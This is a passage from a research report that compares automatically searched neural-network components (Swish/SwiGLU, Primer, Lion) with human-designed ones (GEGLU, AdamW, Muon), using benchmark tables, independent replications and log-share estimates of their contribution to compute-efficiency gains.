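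A year later, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison within a much larger one in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Both tests trained encoder-decoder transformers, which read a passage with one stack of layers and write with another, to fill in missing spans of web text. A lower loss means better predictions of the missing text.

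| Feed-forward block | Final loss, 2020 test | Final loss, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| Gate with no activation | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Without a gate, Swish did slightly worse than ReLU in both tests. A gated model with no activation function achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in the first test and about 80% in the second. GELU worked as well as Swish in the gate. Each final loss comes from a single full-length run, so differences of a few thousandths mean little, but the gap between gated and ungated blocks is much larger.

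Swish did have some advantage over ReLU on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In the test by Narang and colleagues, the ungated Swish model scored 73.8 and the ReLU model scored 71.7. But the GELU model scored 75.8, so a human design again did at least as well as Swish.

Shazeer is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* provides a more independent one. In that paper, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens. Average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 48.29% for the SwiGLU baseline and 48.34% for the same model with GEGLU. Runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by more than this 0.05-point difference.

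### SwiGLU's share of the total

If search gets credit for the whole of SwiGLU, its log share is:

ln(1.17) / ln(3,360) ≈ 1.9%

After the interaction correction, it is:

ln(1.036) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.4%

If the four later components together contributed 2.7x, as the individual training curves suggest, the corrected share would be about 1.4%. The share also depends on which total is used. Gundlach and colleagues measured the 1.17x at a small scale, where the modern transformer was only 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM. Counting from the 2017 transformer would leave out the 352x and reduce the total to about 9.6x.

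| Total | Share with SwiGLU at 1.17x | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9x, modern transformer over LSTM at small scale | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| 9.6x, gains since the first transformers | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| 485x, low end of the extrapolation | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3,360x, central extrapolation | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 35,860x, high end of the extrapolation | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Even the corrected figures overstate search's contribution, because they treat SwiGLU as entirely designed by a program. People designed the gate, which accounts for most of the gain. They had also written down Swish, the function in the gate, before the search found it. Without Swish, developers could have used GEGLU with no loss that these tests can detect.

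The search may still deserve some credit for getting the function noticed. Shazeer cites Ramachandran and colleagues for Swish, not Elfwing and colleagues, whose paper was about reinforcement learning. Any such credit concerns how SwiGLU came about and adds nothing to the measured saving in compute.

### The Evolved Transformer

Other work searched for improvements to the whole transformer. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) used an evolutionary search to find a better translation model, starting from a population of copies of the original transformer. The search space drew on recent human-designed sequence models. Candidates were trained directly on English-German translation, and those that looked promising early on received more training.

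The resulting network did better than the transformer on three translation tasks and one language-modelling task. At a large size it matched the transformer's quality with half as many operations, and at about 7 million parameters it scored 0.7 points higher on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality.

Narang and colleagues could not reproduce the Evolved Transformer's advantage. They rebuilt many published transformer modifications in one codebase and trained each with the same settings. The Evolved Transformer finished with a loss of 1.863, against 1.838 for the ordinary transformer. It used about 11% fewer operations per step, which could explain some of the difference, but it also ran about 12% slower. It did better on SuperGLUE and on answering factual questions, and much worse on summarizing news articles. On English-German translation, the task used in the search, the two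 scored about the same, with 26.58 BLEU for the Evolved Transformer and 26.62 for the ordinary one.

Human designs did little better in this test. Most of the modifications did not help, and those that did were mostly small changes, designs that used more parameters or computation, or ideas developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the settings fixed because they thought a useful improvement should not need retuning. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Automated search is especially likely to find changes that help only in one codebase, because it selects whatever works in the codebase where it runs.

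### Primer

Two years later, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, used a program to edit the individual operations of a transformer, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, instead of choosing among ready-made layers. The transformer was written in TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks. Because the operations were so simple, the search could have built something very unlike a transformer. But 78% of random programs of the same length could not train for more than five minutes, so this search also started from copies of the transformer.

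The program evaluated about 25,000 candidates on a small language-modelling task. Each had a nominal budget of 24 hours on one TPU, but early stopping and shorter training cut the average to about 1.1 hours, or about 27,500 TPU-hours in total. So and colleagues then retrained the best 100 to choose the winner.

*Primer: Searching for Efficient Transformers for Language Modeling* reports that the winning program in an automated search differed from a transformer in many ways. Some of the changes had no effect, such as multiplying certain numbers by −1.12, and one, sharing parameters between two parts of attention, generally made the model worse. After running ablations in two codebases, the researchers recommended two of the changes the search had found. The first squares the output of ReLU in the feed-forward block. The second adds a small filter to attention that combines each word's numbers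 with those of the two words before it.

| Comparison | Reported gain from Primer |
|---|---|
| Original transformer, 35 million parameters | at least 1.7x |
| Original transformer, 110 million parameters | at least 1.8x |
| Original T5 design, 537 million parameters | 4.2x |
| T5 with SwiGLU and RMSNorm, same size | 2x |
| Transformer with GELU, 1.9 billion parameters | 3x |

T5 is Google's 2019 language model, and these gains compare the accelerator time needed to reach the same quality. The fourth row is the most relevant to the search's share, because its baseline already had the human improvements of the period. Primer's gain in that row was 2x at the strengthened baseline's final quality but only 1.2x at the quality the original T5 reached, which took Primer 3,800 TPU-hours and the strengthened baseline 4,600.

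The same experiment makes SwiGLU look much more valuable than Gundlach and colleagues found. SwiGLU and RMSNorm together reduced T5's training time 3.4-fold, and if all of that were credited to SwiGLU, its log share of 3,360x would be 15%. But the model's size was fixed, and the original T5 had nearly stopped improving by the end of its run, so any better design could match it with a small fraction of the training. A developer who could also choose the model's size would gain less. Comparisons like these can be "gamed" by training the baseline for too long, as So and colleagues acknowledge, and they copied T5's published settings to avoid the charge.

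So and colleagues argue that squared ReLU captures the benefit of gated layers without the extra parameters. It is equivalent to a ReLU gate whose two input projections share the same weights. Part of what the search found therefore overlaps with what Shazeer had designed by hand, so the gains from the two cannot simply be multiplied.

In the Tencent test, squared ReLU scored 48.78%, about half a point above the SwiGLU baseline with the same number of parameters. This gain would count as significant on its own, but Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes, and with that many some will look good by chance. It remained significant under a more lenient correction for this, but not under their strictest one. They used the same training recipe for every model, so tuning might have improved squared ReLU's score, and they did not test Primer's attention filter.

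If Primer's 2x gain over the SwiGLU baseline is accurate, it would be the largest shown by any searched component in language models. Adding it to the reconstruction would raise the total to about 6,700x, and Primer would account for about 8% of that on a log scale. The gain would count as progress only to the extent that developers adopted Primer's changes, and So and colleagues found it only in models that predict the next word. In encoder-decoder models that fill in missing text, Primer did no better than the baseline with SwiGLU.

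## Comparisons of the optimizers Adam, Lion and Muon

Optimizers allow a more direct comparison between search and human design than network structures do, because a researcher can change the optimizer and keep the network, the data and the number of training steps the same. Any difference in the result then comes from the optimizer and its settings. People designed Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) and Muon (Keller Jordan et al., 2024). Lion came from a program search at Google, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023).

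### The update rules of Adam and Lion

At each training step, the computer works out a gradient g for every parameter w, which gives the rate at which the error rises as that parameter increases. SGD subtracts a multiple of g. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter and combines them:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average m, called momentum, smooths the gradient over recent steps. The average v tracks the gradient's typical squared size, so dividing by √v gives every parameter a step of similar size, however large its gradients are. β₁ is usually 0.9 and β₂ is usually 0.999. AdamW also applies weight decay, subtracting η × λ × w at each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay.

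Lion keeps only the momentum and uses only the sign of the result:

w ← w − η × sign(β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g)

m ← β₂ × m + (1 − β₂) × g

The sign is +1 or −1, so Lion moves every parameter by exactly the learning rate η at each step, apart from weight decay. Weight decay works as in AdamW, β₁ is 0.9, and β₂ is 0.99.

Suppose one parameter's gradient is always 0.1 and another's is always 10. SGD moves the second parameter 100 times as far as the first, while Adam and Lion move both by about η. If the second gradient instead alternates between 10 and −10, Adam's momentum nearly cancels out while v stays large, so Adam moves the parameter by only about a twentieth of η. Lion still moves it back and forth by the full η at each step. This makes Lion more sensitive to gradient noise, which increases when each step uses fewer examples.

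Lion stores one number per parameter, while Adam stores two. In one test by Chen and colleagues, training an image model with AdamW required at least 16 TPU chips to provide enough memory, while Lion needed 8. Lion's steps were also usually 2% to 15% faster. Counting the operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy does not measure the memory saved.

### How the search found Lion

Chen and colleagues represented each candidate optimizer as a short program that took the parameters, their gradients, the learning rate and two variables for storing history, and returned the update. AdamW also needs two such variables, so no candidate could use more memory than it does. The programs could use 45 common mathematical functions and any number of lines. The researchers tried adding loops and conditions but left them out because the results did not improve.

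The search started from 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle, the evolutionary program picked two candidates at random, copied the better one, and changed the copy by inserting a line, deleting a line or altering one input to a line. It then discarded the oldest candidate, as in the AmoebaNet search. Starting from AdamW mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues tested more than two million random programs, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution also did better than tuning only AdamW's constants, even when the tuning used four times as much compute. So on the small tasks, the gain came from changing the form of the update rule.

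To limit compute, the researchers scored each program on a small training task that took at most 20 minutes on one TPU. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but a quick symbolic check found that about 90% were equivalent to programs already scored, so only 20,000 to 30,000 had to be run. Five searches, followed by another round starting from the best program, took about 3,000 TPU-days.

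Scores on the small tasks were a poor guide to performance on large ones. As a search went on, its best score on the small task kept rising, but at some point performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. In half of 50 runs, this decline began early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks. A program had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger before it went on to one 100 times larger. The models they eventually wanted to train could require more than 10,000 times as much compute as the original task.

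The winning program still had unnecessary steps after the computer had stripped out lines with no effect on the output. People found that they could delete a clipping step and an arcsine with no loss of quality. Three other lines took the sign of the momentum in a roundabout way, by squaring it, taking the square root and dividing the momentum by the result. The program also updated its stored average twice, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the two updates are equivalent to one with a constant of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is Lion's β₂. The unrounded constants would give about 0.997, so rounding them changed the rule slightly.

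### How new the rule is

People set up the search, picked Lion from several programs it found, and simplified the result by hand. Some of the programs resembled the human-designed optimizers AdaBelief and AdaGrad. Chen and colleagues list the manual simplification as a limitation, along with a search space that favours rules similar to existing ones.

People had the idea of using only the sign of the gradient before Lion. Lion's closest relatives are signSGD, which Bernstein and colleagues published in 2018, and its momentum version, Signum, which steps by the sign of the momentum. Unlike Signum, Lion gives the current gradient extra weight before taking the sign. NAdam, an older human design, also adds the current gradient to the momentum, but it uses one constant both to store the momentum and to mix it into the update, while Lion uses two.

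Chen and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by training two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like words. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimizer in the table.

| Optimizer | Origin | Accuracy, small model | Accuracy, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Program search, simplified by people | 79.46% | 80.77% |
| AdamW | People | 78.89% | 80.12% |
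| Sign of momentum, β = 0.99 | People | 78.19% | 79.90% |
| PowerSign | Reinforcement learning search | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | Reinforcement learning search | 77.37% | 78.50% |

The extra weight on the current gradient raised accuracy by about 1.3 points on the small model and 0.9 on the base model, which moved a sign-based method from below AdamW to above it. Lion is therefore a new form made mostly of known parts, and people could have written it down at any time after 2018.

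### Lion's reported gains

Chen and colleagues report the largest savings for images. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing random noise, and researchers often score the output by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. On 256 × 256 images, Lion reached AdamW's final FID in 2.3 times fewer steps and finished at 4.1, against 4.7 for AdamW. These runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas the usual practice is to lower it near the end. Independent tests on language models have since found that lowering it can change which optimizer is ahead, so the 2.3x saving may not hold in ordinary use.

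For image classifiers pretrained on Google's internal collection of 300 million photographs, Chen and colleagues report that Lion reduced pretraining compute by 3x when measured on the standard ImageNet test and 5x on a version with corrected labels. These figures compare a vision transformer trained with Lion to a model twice its size trained with AdamW, so they include the benefit of a smaller network as well as faster training.

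The results for language models were mixed, and the paper's abstract describes Lion's performance on them as "similar or better". On two small text datasets, Lion matched AdamW's loss with 1.5 to 1.6 times less training for a model with 336 million parameters. On one of the datasets, the gain rose to 2x for a model with 731 million. Chen and colleagues then trained models of 1.1 billion to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from a much larger dataset and saw no difference in loss between Lion and Adafactor, a variant of Adam that uses less memory. Lion scored slightly higher on downstream tasks (61.7 against 61.3 on language understanding for the largest model), but they consider loss arguably the more reliable measure.

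Chen and colleagues suggest that the sign operation adds noise, which discourages a network from memorizing its training examples. This could explain both results. They report that the vision transformer trained with Lion had a higher training error than the one trained with AdamW but was 2 points more accurate on new images. Such noise would help most when data is scarce. They left their largest model out of the comparison on one of the small text collections because it overfitted so badly. In a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, a model would see little text more than once, so the noise would probably help less.

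The paper reports other limits. Lion's advantage over AdamW on the base vision transformer fell from 2.0 points to 0.65 when the researchers added strong image distortions. SGD, AdamW and Lion all finished between 76.2% and 76.5% on the ResNet-50 classifier. Lion did best with 4,096 images per step and AdamW with 256, and Lion probably has no advantage with fewer than 64. Lion also did no better than AdamW on a small text-to-image model.

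### Independent tests of Lion

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers trained models on one, two, four and eight times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter). They tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the final loss, until no further change helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale.

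Wen and colleagues then fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the loss of each of the other optimizers. Dividing this estimate by the number of tokens the other optimizer used gives a compute-equivalent gain if both optimizers use the same number of operations per token.

On this measure Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as model size increased. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using one value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

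Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours and varying model size, run length and batch size (the amount of text used for each step). They tuned each optimizer on runs of roughly the length the Chinchilla rule recommends and mostly reused those settings for longer runs.

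Lion's results depended on the batch size, as its update rule would suggest. For a model with 124 million parameters, Lion did poorly with 16,000 tokens per step. With 131,000, it beat AdamW in short runs, and with 262,000 it remained competitive in a run of 16.8 billion tokens. It also overtook AdamW when the warm-up was at least four times as long as usual. But with 720 million parameters and about a million tokens per step, a setting that should suit it, Lion fell well behind. Semenov and colleagues found the same for Signum, so the part of Lion's rule that the search added did not prevent the poor result.

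Both tests contradict the trend in Chen and colleagues' small language experiments, where Lion's gain grew with model size. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both optimizers, so a poorly tuned baseline is not an obvious explanation. The small datasets may partly explain the discrepancy. Their own large-scale comparison found no difference in loss, which is closer to the later results.

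Wen and colleagues also summarize two other comparisons. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues tested optimizers on models that fill in missing text. The optimizers' ranking changed during the final reduction of the learning rate, and a properly tuned AdamW remained competitive. A 2025 study by a separate group, whose first author is a different Zhao from the one on the Tencent test, found that the alternatives it covered learned more slowly than AdamW.

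### The human-designed rivals

Adam's gain over SGD depends on the network. On ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.12 points of accuracy between AdamW and SGD, but SGD did worse than AdamW on the other networks they tried. Semenov and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier research, with little difference for many image models and a large difference for language models. The 1.67x gain from the component tests in small transformers falls between these.

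Muon takes a different approach from both Adam and Lion. A layer's parameters form a table, or matrix, and Muon updates the whole matrix together. Any matrix breaks down into a set of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

M = U × Σ × Vᵀ

The momentum M for one layer can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ contains their strengths. A few strong directions usually dominate the update. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so the network also learns from the weak ones.

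Computing the breakdown directly would be slow, so Muon repeats a formula that needs only matrix multiplication. In the version used by Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, each pass changes a singular value s as follows:

s ← 3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

Muon usually runs five orthogonalization passes on each update matrix. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after the first pass and 0.99 after the second, then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1. Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW updates the other parameters, including the table that turns tokens into numbers.

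The table gives several measurements of Muon's gain over AdamW in language models. The figures in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) come from more than 250 runs on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Models | Basis | Muon's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million parameters | Tokens | up to 1.4x |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | Tokens | 1.1x |
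| Volkova and colleagues | Llama design | Tokens | 1.41x |
| Volkova and colleagues | OLMo design | Tokens | 2.08x |
| Volkova and colleagues | OLMo design | Running time | 1.01x |

An earlier report by Liu and colleagues at Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, put the gain at about 2x.

### Why the estimates for Muon differ

Some of the spread comes from weak baselines. Many optimizer papers copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe sped up training by as much as 2x for a model with 100 million parameters. Against that baseline, an optimizer that only equalled a well-tuned AdamW would look up to twice as fast. Tuning the learning rate gave a speedup at least as large as any they measured from a new optimizer, whether people designed it or an automated search found it.

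Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the rate falls, so Wen and colleagues compare only finished runs. Semenov and colleagues found that lowering the rate to 1% of its peak gave much better results than stopping at 10%, a common choice. In one of their tests, changing the final rate, the weight decay and one other setting together reversed the ranking of AdamW and SOAP, a human-designed optimizer that also works on whole matrices.

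Longer runs can also change the ranking. Semenov and colleagues found that, with small batches, a version of Muon was best for runs of 1 billion tokens, but AdamW closed the gap as the runs grew longer. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was usually best up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, after which SOAP overtook it. They used larger batches than Semenov and colleagues and tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the network, which may be why Muon did better in their tests.

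It is less clear what happens at larger model sizes. Muon's gain in Wen and colleagues' tests fell from up to 1.4x to 1.1x as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters it no longer improved the average score on downstream tasks. Their fitted curves predict that AdamW would slightly beat Muon at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of data. However, Volkova and colleagues show that fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer gives unstable constants. For AdamW, one of these constants was 4,966 with an error of 4,612, because quite different sets of constants fit the same runs almost equally well. They fit a single law for all optimizers instead:

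L = A / (ρ_N × N)^α + B / (ρ_D × D)^β + E

This is the Chinchilla law with two factors added, ρ_N for how much larger a model seems than it is and ρ_D for how much more data it seems to have been trained on. Both are 1 for AdamW. Muon's ρ_N was close to 1, so nearly all of its gain came from learning more from each token, and its values of ρ_D are the 1.41x and 2.08x in the table. When Volkova and colleagues fitted the laws to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shared law's error was less than half that of the separate laws. This weakens the prediction for 7 billion parameters, but it does not account for the decline that Wen and colleagues measured directly.

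In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models at NVIDIA, including a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while using batches twice as large. AdamW's training became unstable as batches grew, but Muon and SOAP still worked at up to 100 million tokens per step. Large batches let a developer spread a run over more chips, so this advantage may shorten a run without reducing its operations. Downstream scores were mixed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon was 4.5 points ahead on coding and 3.3 points behind on mathematics. Khona and colleagues do not give a compute-equivalent gain. They also set learning rates by matching the typical size of the optimizers' updates instead of tuning each optimizer fully, which protects less against an unfair baseline than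 the sweeps on smaller models.

An optimizer that saves tokens may save little or no running time. Volkova and colleagues' 2.08x gain in tokens was only a 1.01x gain in running time on their machines, although their fit also suggested that models trained with Muon behaved as if they were 22% larger. Akhtar and colleagues trained language models with 17.7 million and 33.6 million parameters on a single GPU, after trying 23 configurations of each optimizer. At equal data, Muon's average loss over the run was 3% to 4% lower than AdamW's. At equal time, it was 3% to 7% higher, because Muon's update took more than half of the running time and AdamW's took less than a tenth. For two small image models, Muon did better on both measures, by about 20% at equal time.

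Akhtar and colleagues also found that when only one random configuration was tried, Muon's loss was on average 13.7% worse than the best available, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With five tries, the gaps fell to 1.7% and 0.4%. They caution that their results, from small models and unoptimized code, are a poor guide to running time at large scale, where the relative overhead of Muon's update is much lower.

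### Other searches for optimizers

PowerSign and AddSign, the weakest optimizers in the table of vision transformer results, came from *Neural Optimizer Search* (2017), which used reinforcement learning to assemble update rules from gradients, running averages and simple operations. The search could not change how the averages worked, which is where Lion improves on Signum. Both rules had beaten human designs in their original tests, but they were 1.2 to 1.6 points less accurate than AdamW when Chen and colleagues retested them. Chen and colleagues designed a competing optimizer, but they did tune the learning rate and weight decay for both rules.

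VeLO, which Metz and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a neural network to compute the updates, so training that network replaces the search over formulas. Chen and colleagues argue that optimizers of this kind, typically trained on a limited number of small tasks, do not work well on much larger models and longer runs. They did not include VeLO in their experiments.

A more recent search produced a rule that resembles a blend of Adam and Lion. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved 50 candidates over 50 generations, combining seven human-chosen terms such as the gradient's sign and Adam's m/√v. The search took 13 hours on one GPU. The winner was:

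w ← w − η × (0.73 × sign(g) + 3.63 × m / (√v + ε))

The winning candidate in Marfinetz's search averaged 0.895 on three small image datasets, against 0.872 for Adam, using a score that is mostly accuracy. But the networks were tiny, the final runs lasted only 1,000 steps, and there was only one search. The candidate included its own warm-up and gradual reduction of the learning rate, and Marfinetz did not test the new formula separately from this schedule. Given how much schedules alone affect other comparisons, the formula may have contributed little. He did not compare the candidate with Lion.

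### The largest gain that replicates

For language models, the largest gain from a searched optimizer that independent tests support is close to 1x. Lion finished between 5% behind AdamW and slightly ahead of it in Wen and colleagues' tests, and it did worse than AdamW at the largest size that Semenov and colleagues tried. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, Lion adds almost nothing to the log share. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizers that treat each parameter separately, which include Lion, averaged less than 1.2x over a tuned AdamW. If Lion reached that ceiling, its share would be:

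ln(1.2) / ln(3,360) ≈ 2.2%

The same calculation gives Muon about 1.2% at a gain of 1.1x and 4.1% at 1.4x, so Muon, the human design, did better than Lion in the one benchmark that tuned both heavily and measured gains in tokens. Neither benchmark covered image models, so Lion's gains of 2.3x for diffusion and 3x to 5x for image pretraining rest on Chen and colleagues' own experiments.

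## What released models and public speed records use

Benchmarks of Lion do not show whether developers chose it, or any other component found by automated search, for large training runs. A developer spending millions of dollars on one run has good reason to pick components that work, and also to avoid unfamiliar ones. Wide adoption therefore shows that developers trust a component, but not how much compute it saves.

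### The components of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in the pretraining of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose them because they were among the most capable open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 largely on DeepSeek-V2, so he covered those three as well. He included methods the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them, and work the developers cited as inspiring a change.

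Llama 3 uses 24 of the 36 entries and DeepSeek-V3 uses 17. People designed all five entries that both models use: the transformer, rotary position encoding, AdamW, byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into tokens) and ZeRO, which divides a model's parameters, gradients and optimizer averages among many chips.

Barnett wanted to know how much compute each innovation took to develop, and he did not record whether a person or a program came up with it. The table sorts his entries using the earlier distinction between searched and human-designed components, and none is clearly searched.

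| Category | Entries | Human-designed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 6 | SwiGLU, higher base frequency for rotary encoding |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 4 | |
| Cheaper or faster training steps | 7 | 7 | |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | Chinchilla law, Llama 3 scaling laws |
| Training on many chips | 9 | 9 | |
| Optimizer, loss and other training methods | 6 | 6 | |
| Total | 36 | 32 | 4 |

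Of the four unclear cases, SwiGLU has the best claim to be a searched component. A search found Swish, the function it uses, but people had already published that function, and people designed the gate around it. The other three cases could count only in the weakest sense, as tuned settings. The base frequency is a constant that controls how fast the rotation angles change along a text, and raising it helps a model handle longer inputs. The two scaling laws are formulas that people fitted to many training runs. SwiGLU makes up about 3% of the list, and all four cases make up 11%.

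These percentages are a poor substitute for log shares because every entry counts equally. The transformer and SwiGLU are one entry each, but in the component tests the transformer gave a gain of hundreds of times at large budgets and SwiGLU at most 1.17x. Some ideas also appear twice. For example, DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, is listed separately from the earlier paper on the method. Barnett marks 13 entries, including FlashAttention, as more efficient ways to do a mathematically equivalent calculation. Counting operations mostly misses such gains, and without these entries SwiGLU is one of 23, or about 4%.

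The list also depends on what developers chose to cite. Barnett notes that developers tend to cite their own organization's work, and 5 of DeepSeek-V3's 17 entries came from DeepSeek. SwiGLU and RMSNorm appear only under Llama 3, although DeepSeek-V3's released code also uses a Swish gate. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use a component.

Barnett's estimates show that human design can also take a lot of compute. He added up the compute for the training runs reported in each paper and got 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the transformer, 5.6 × 10^20 for SwiGLU and about 10^23 for the Chinchilla law. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5x a year. The SwiGLU figure covers only Shazeer's paper, so it leaves out the search that found Swish. He also had no way to include unpublished failed experiments. His figures therefore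 cannot settle whether searching for components takes more compute than designing them, but they show that it would be unfair to count development compute only for searches.

### Newer open models

Barnett's latest entry dates from December 2024. Since then, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese open-weight models, have adopted the optimizer Muon, according to METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do. People designed both Muon and AdamW, the optimizer it replaced.

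According to Khona and colleagues, AdamW-style optimizers remain the most common in language model pretraining, partly because they are easy to run on many chips. AdamW updates each parameter separately, so developers can divide its stored averages among chips in any way. Muon needs the whole matrix for a layer, and the usual ways of dividing up the work split these matrices, so Khona and colleagues had to build a system that gives each chip complete layers.

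Lion does not have this problem because it also updates each parameter separately. Developers could have switched to it with little engineering, yet Muon spread to the largest open models and Lion did not, most likely because Lion's gain on language models is close to zero.

MosaicML trained MPT-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters released in 2023, with Lion. Chen and colleagues had found no difference in loss between Lion and Adafactor at almost the same size, so this choice does not imply a saving in training operations. NVIDIA used squared ReLU, the activation that Primer's search found, in Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters released in 2024. Neither release shows how much the component helped, since that would take a second training run of the same size without it.

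People designed other parts of newer models. Khona and colleagues describe two mixture-of-experts models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts. Nemotron-3-Nano sends each token to six of them, and Qwen3 sends it to eight. Nemotron-3-Nano also has a separate shared expert. Both models use grouped-query attention, which is on Barnett's list for Llama 3. This technique reduces the information a model must store while generating text, so developers may adopt it even if it saves nothing in training.

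Three components that arguably came from automated search have been used in large released models: SwiGLU, squared ReLU and Lion. Only SwiGLU is standard, and the human-designed GEGLU could have been used instead.

The count covers only models with published recipes. Barnett's list leaves out the closed models of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are often trained at the largest scales. Google researchers ran the searches behind Swish, Primer and Lion, so Google's own models are more likely than most to contain parts found by automated search, which outsiders cannot count.

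### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a much more detailed record of changes to a single model. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) run it from a code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 4% on (geometric) average. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens.

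Contestants may change almost anything except the training and test text, including the batch size, passage length, architecture and optimizer. Because the final loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target, with less than a 1% chance that luck explains the result. The organizers waive this requirement for changes that only make the software faster. Later tests found that at least two records set under this waiver had an average loss of 3.281, just above the target. The organizers let them stand because they suspected that a small change of their own had caused the excess.

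METR counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. By June 2026 it had fallen to 1.29 minutes (77.34 seconds), according to a post by Wang (2026).

Most of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic. When the record stood at about three minutes, a 15x gain over the start, the winning code needed only 0.73 billion tokens, or 13.7 times fewer than Karpathy's. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), had language models estimate the operations behind each record. He found that changes other than fewer operations account for only about 1.1x of the whole speedup. (Gundlach was also the first author of the component tests that produced the 3,360x reconstruction.)

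The 1.1x is a net figure. Spreading Muon's extra work across the GPUs gave a 1.16x speedup, and upgrading PyTorch then cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, a further 1.09x, with no change to the model. Other changes, including Muon itself, made each step slower and offset part of these gains. Software improvements continued in 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes, which total 28 seconds. Changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds, and engineering saved 9.

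Gundlach also had the AI model Claude assign each record to the single category that described it best, such as architecture or optimizer, and checked a sample by hand. Architecture contributed the most. This category includes activations, skip connections and similar design choices, but not larger changes such as replacing the transformer with a different kind of model. An activation found by automated search would therefore fall in the same category as a skip connection designed by a contestant. Many records also combine several changes, which a single label can't fully describe.

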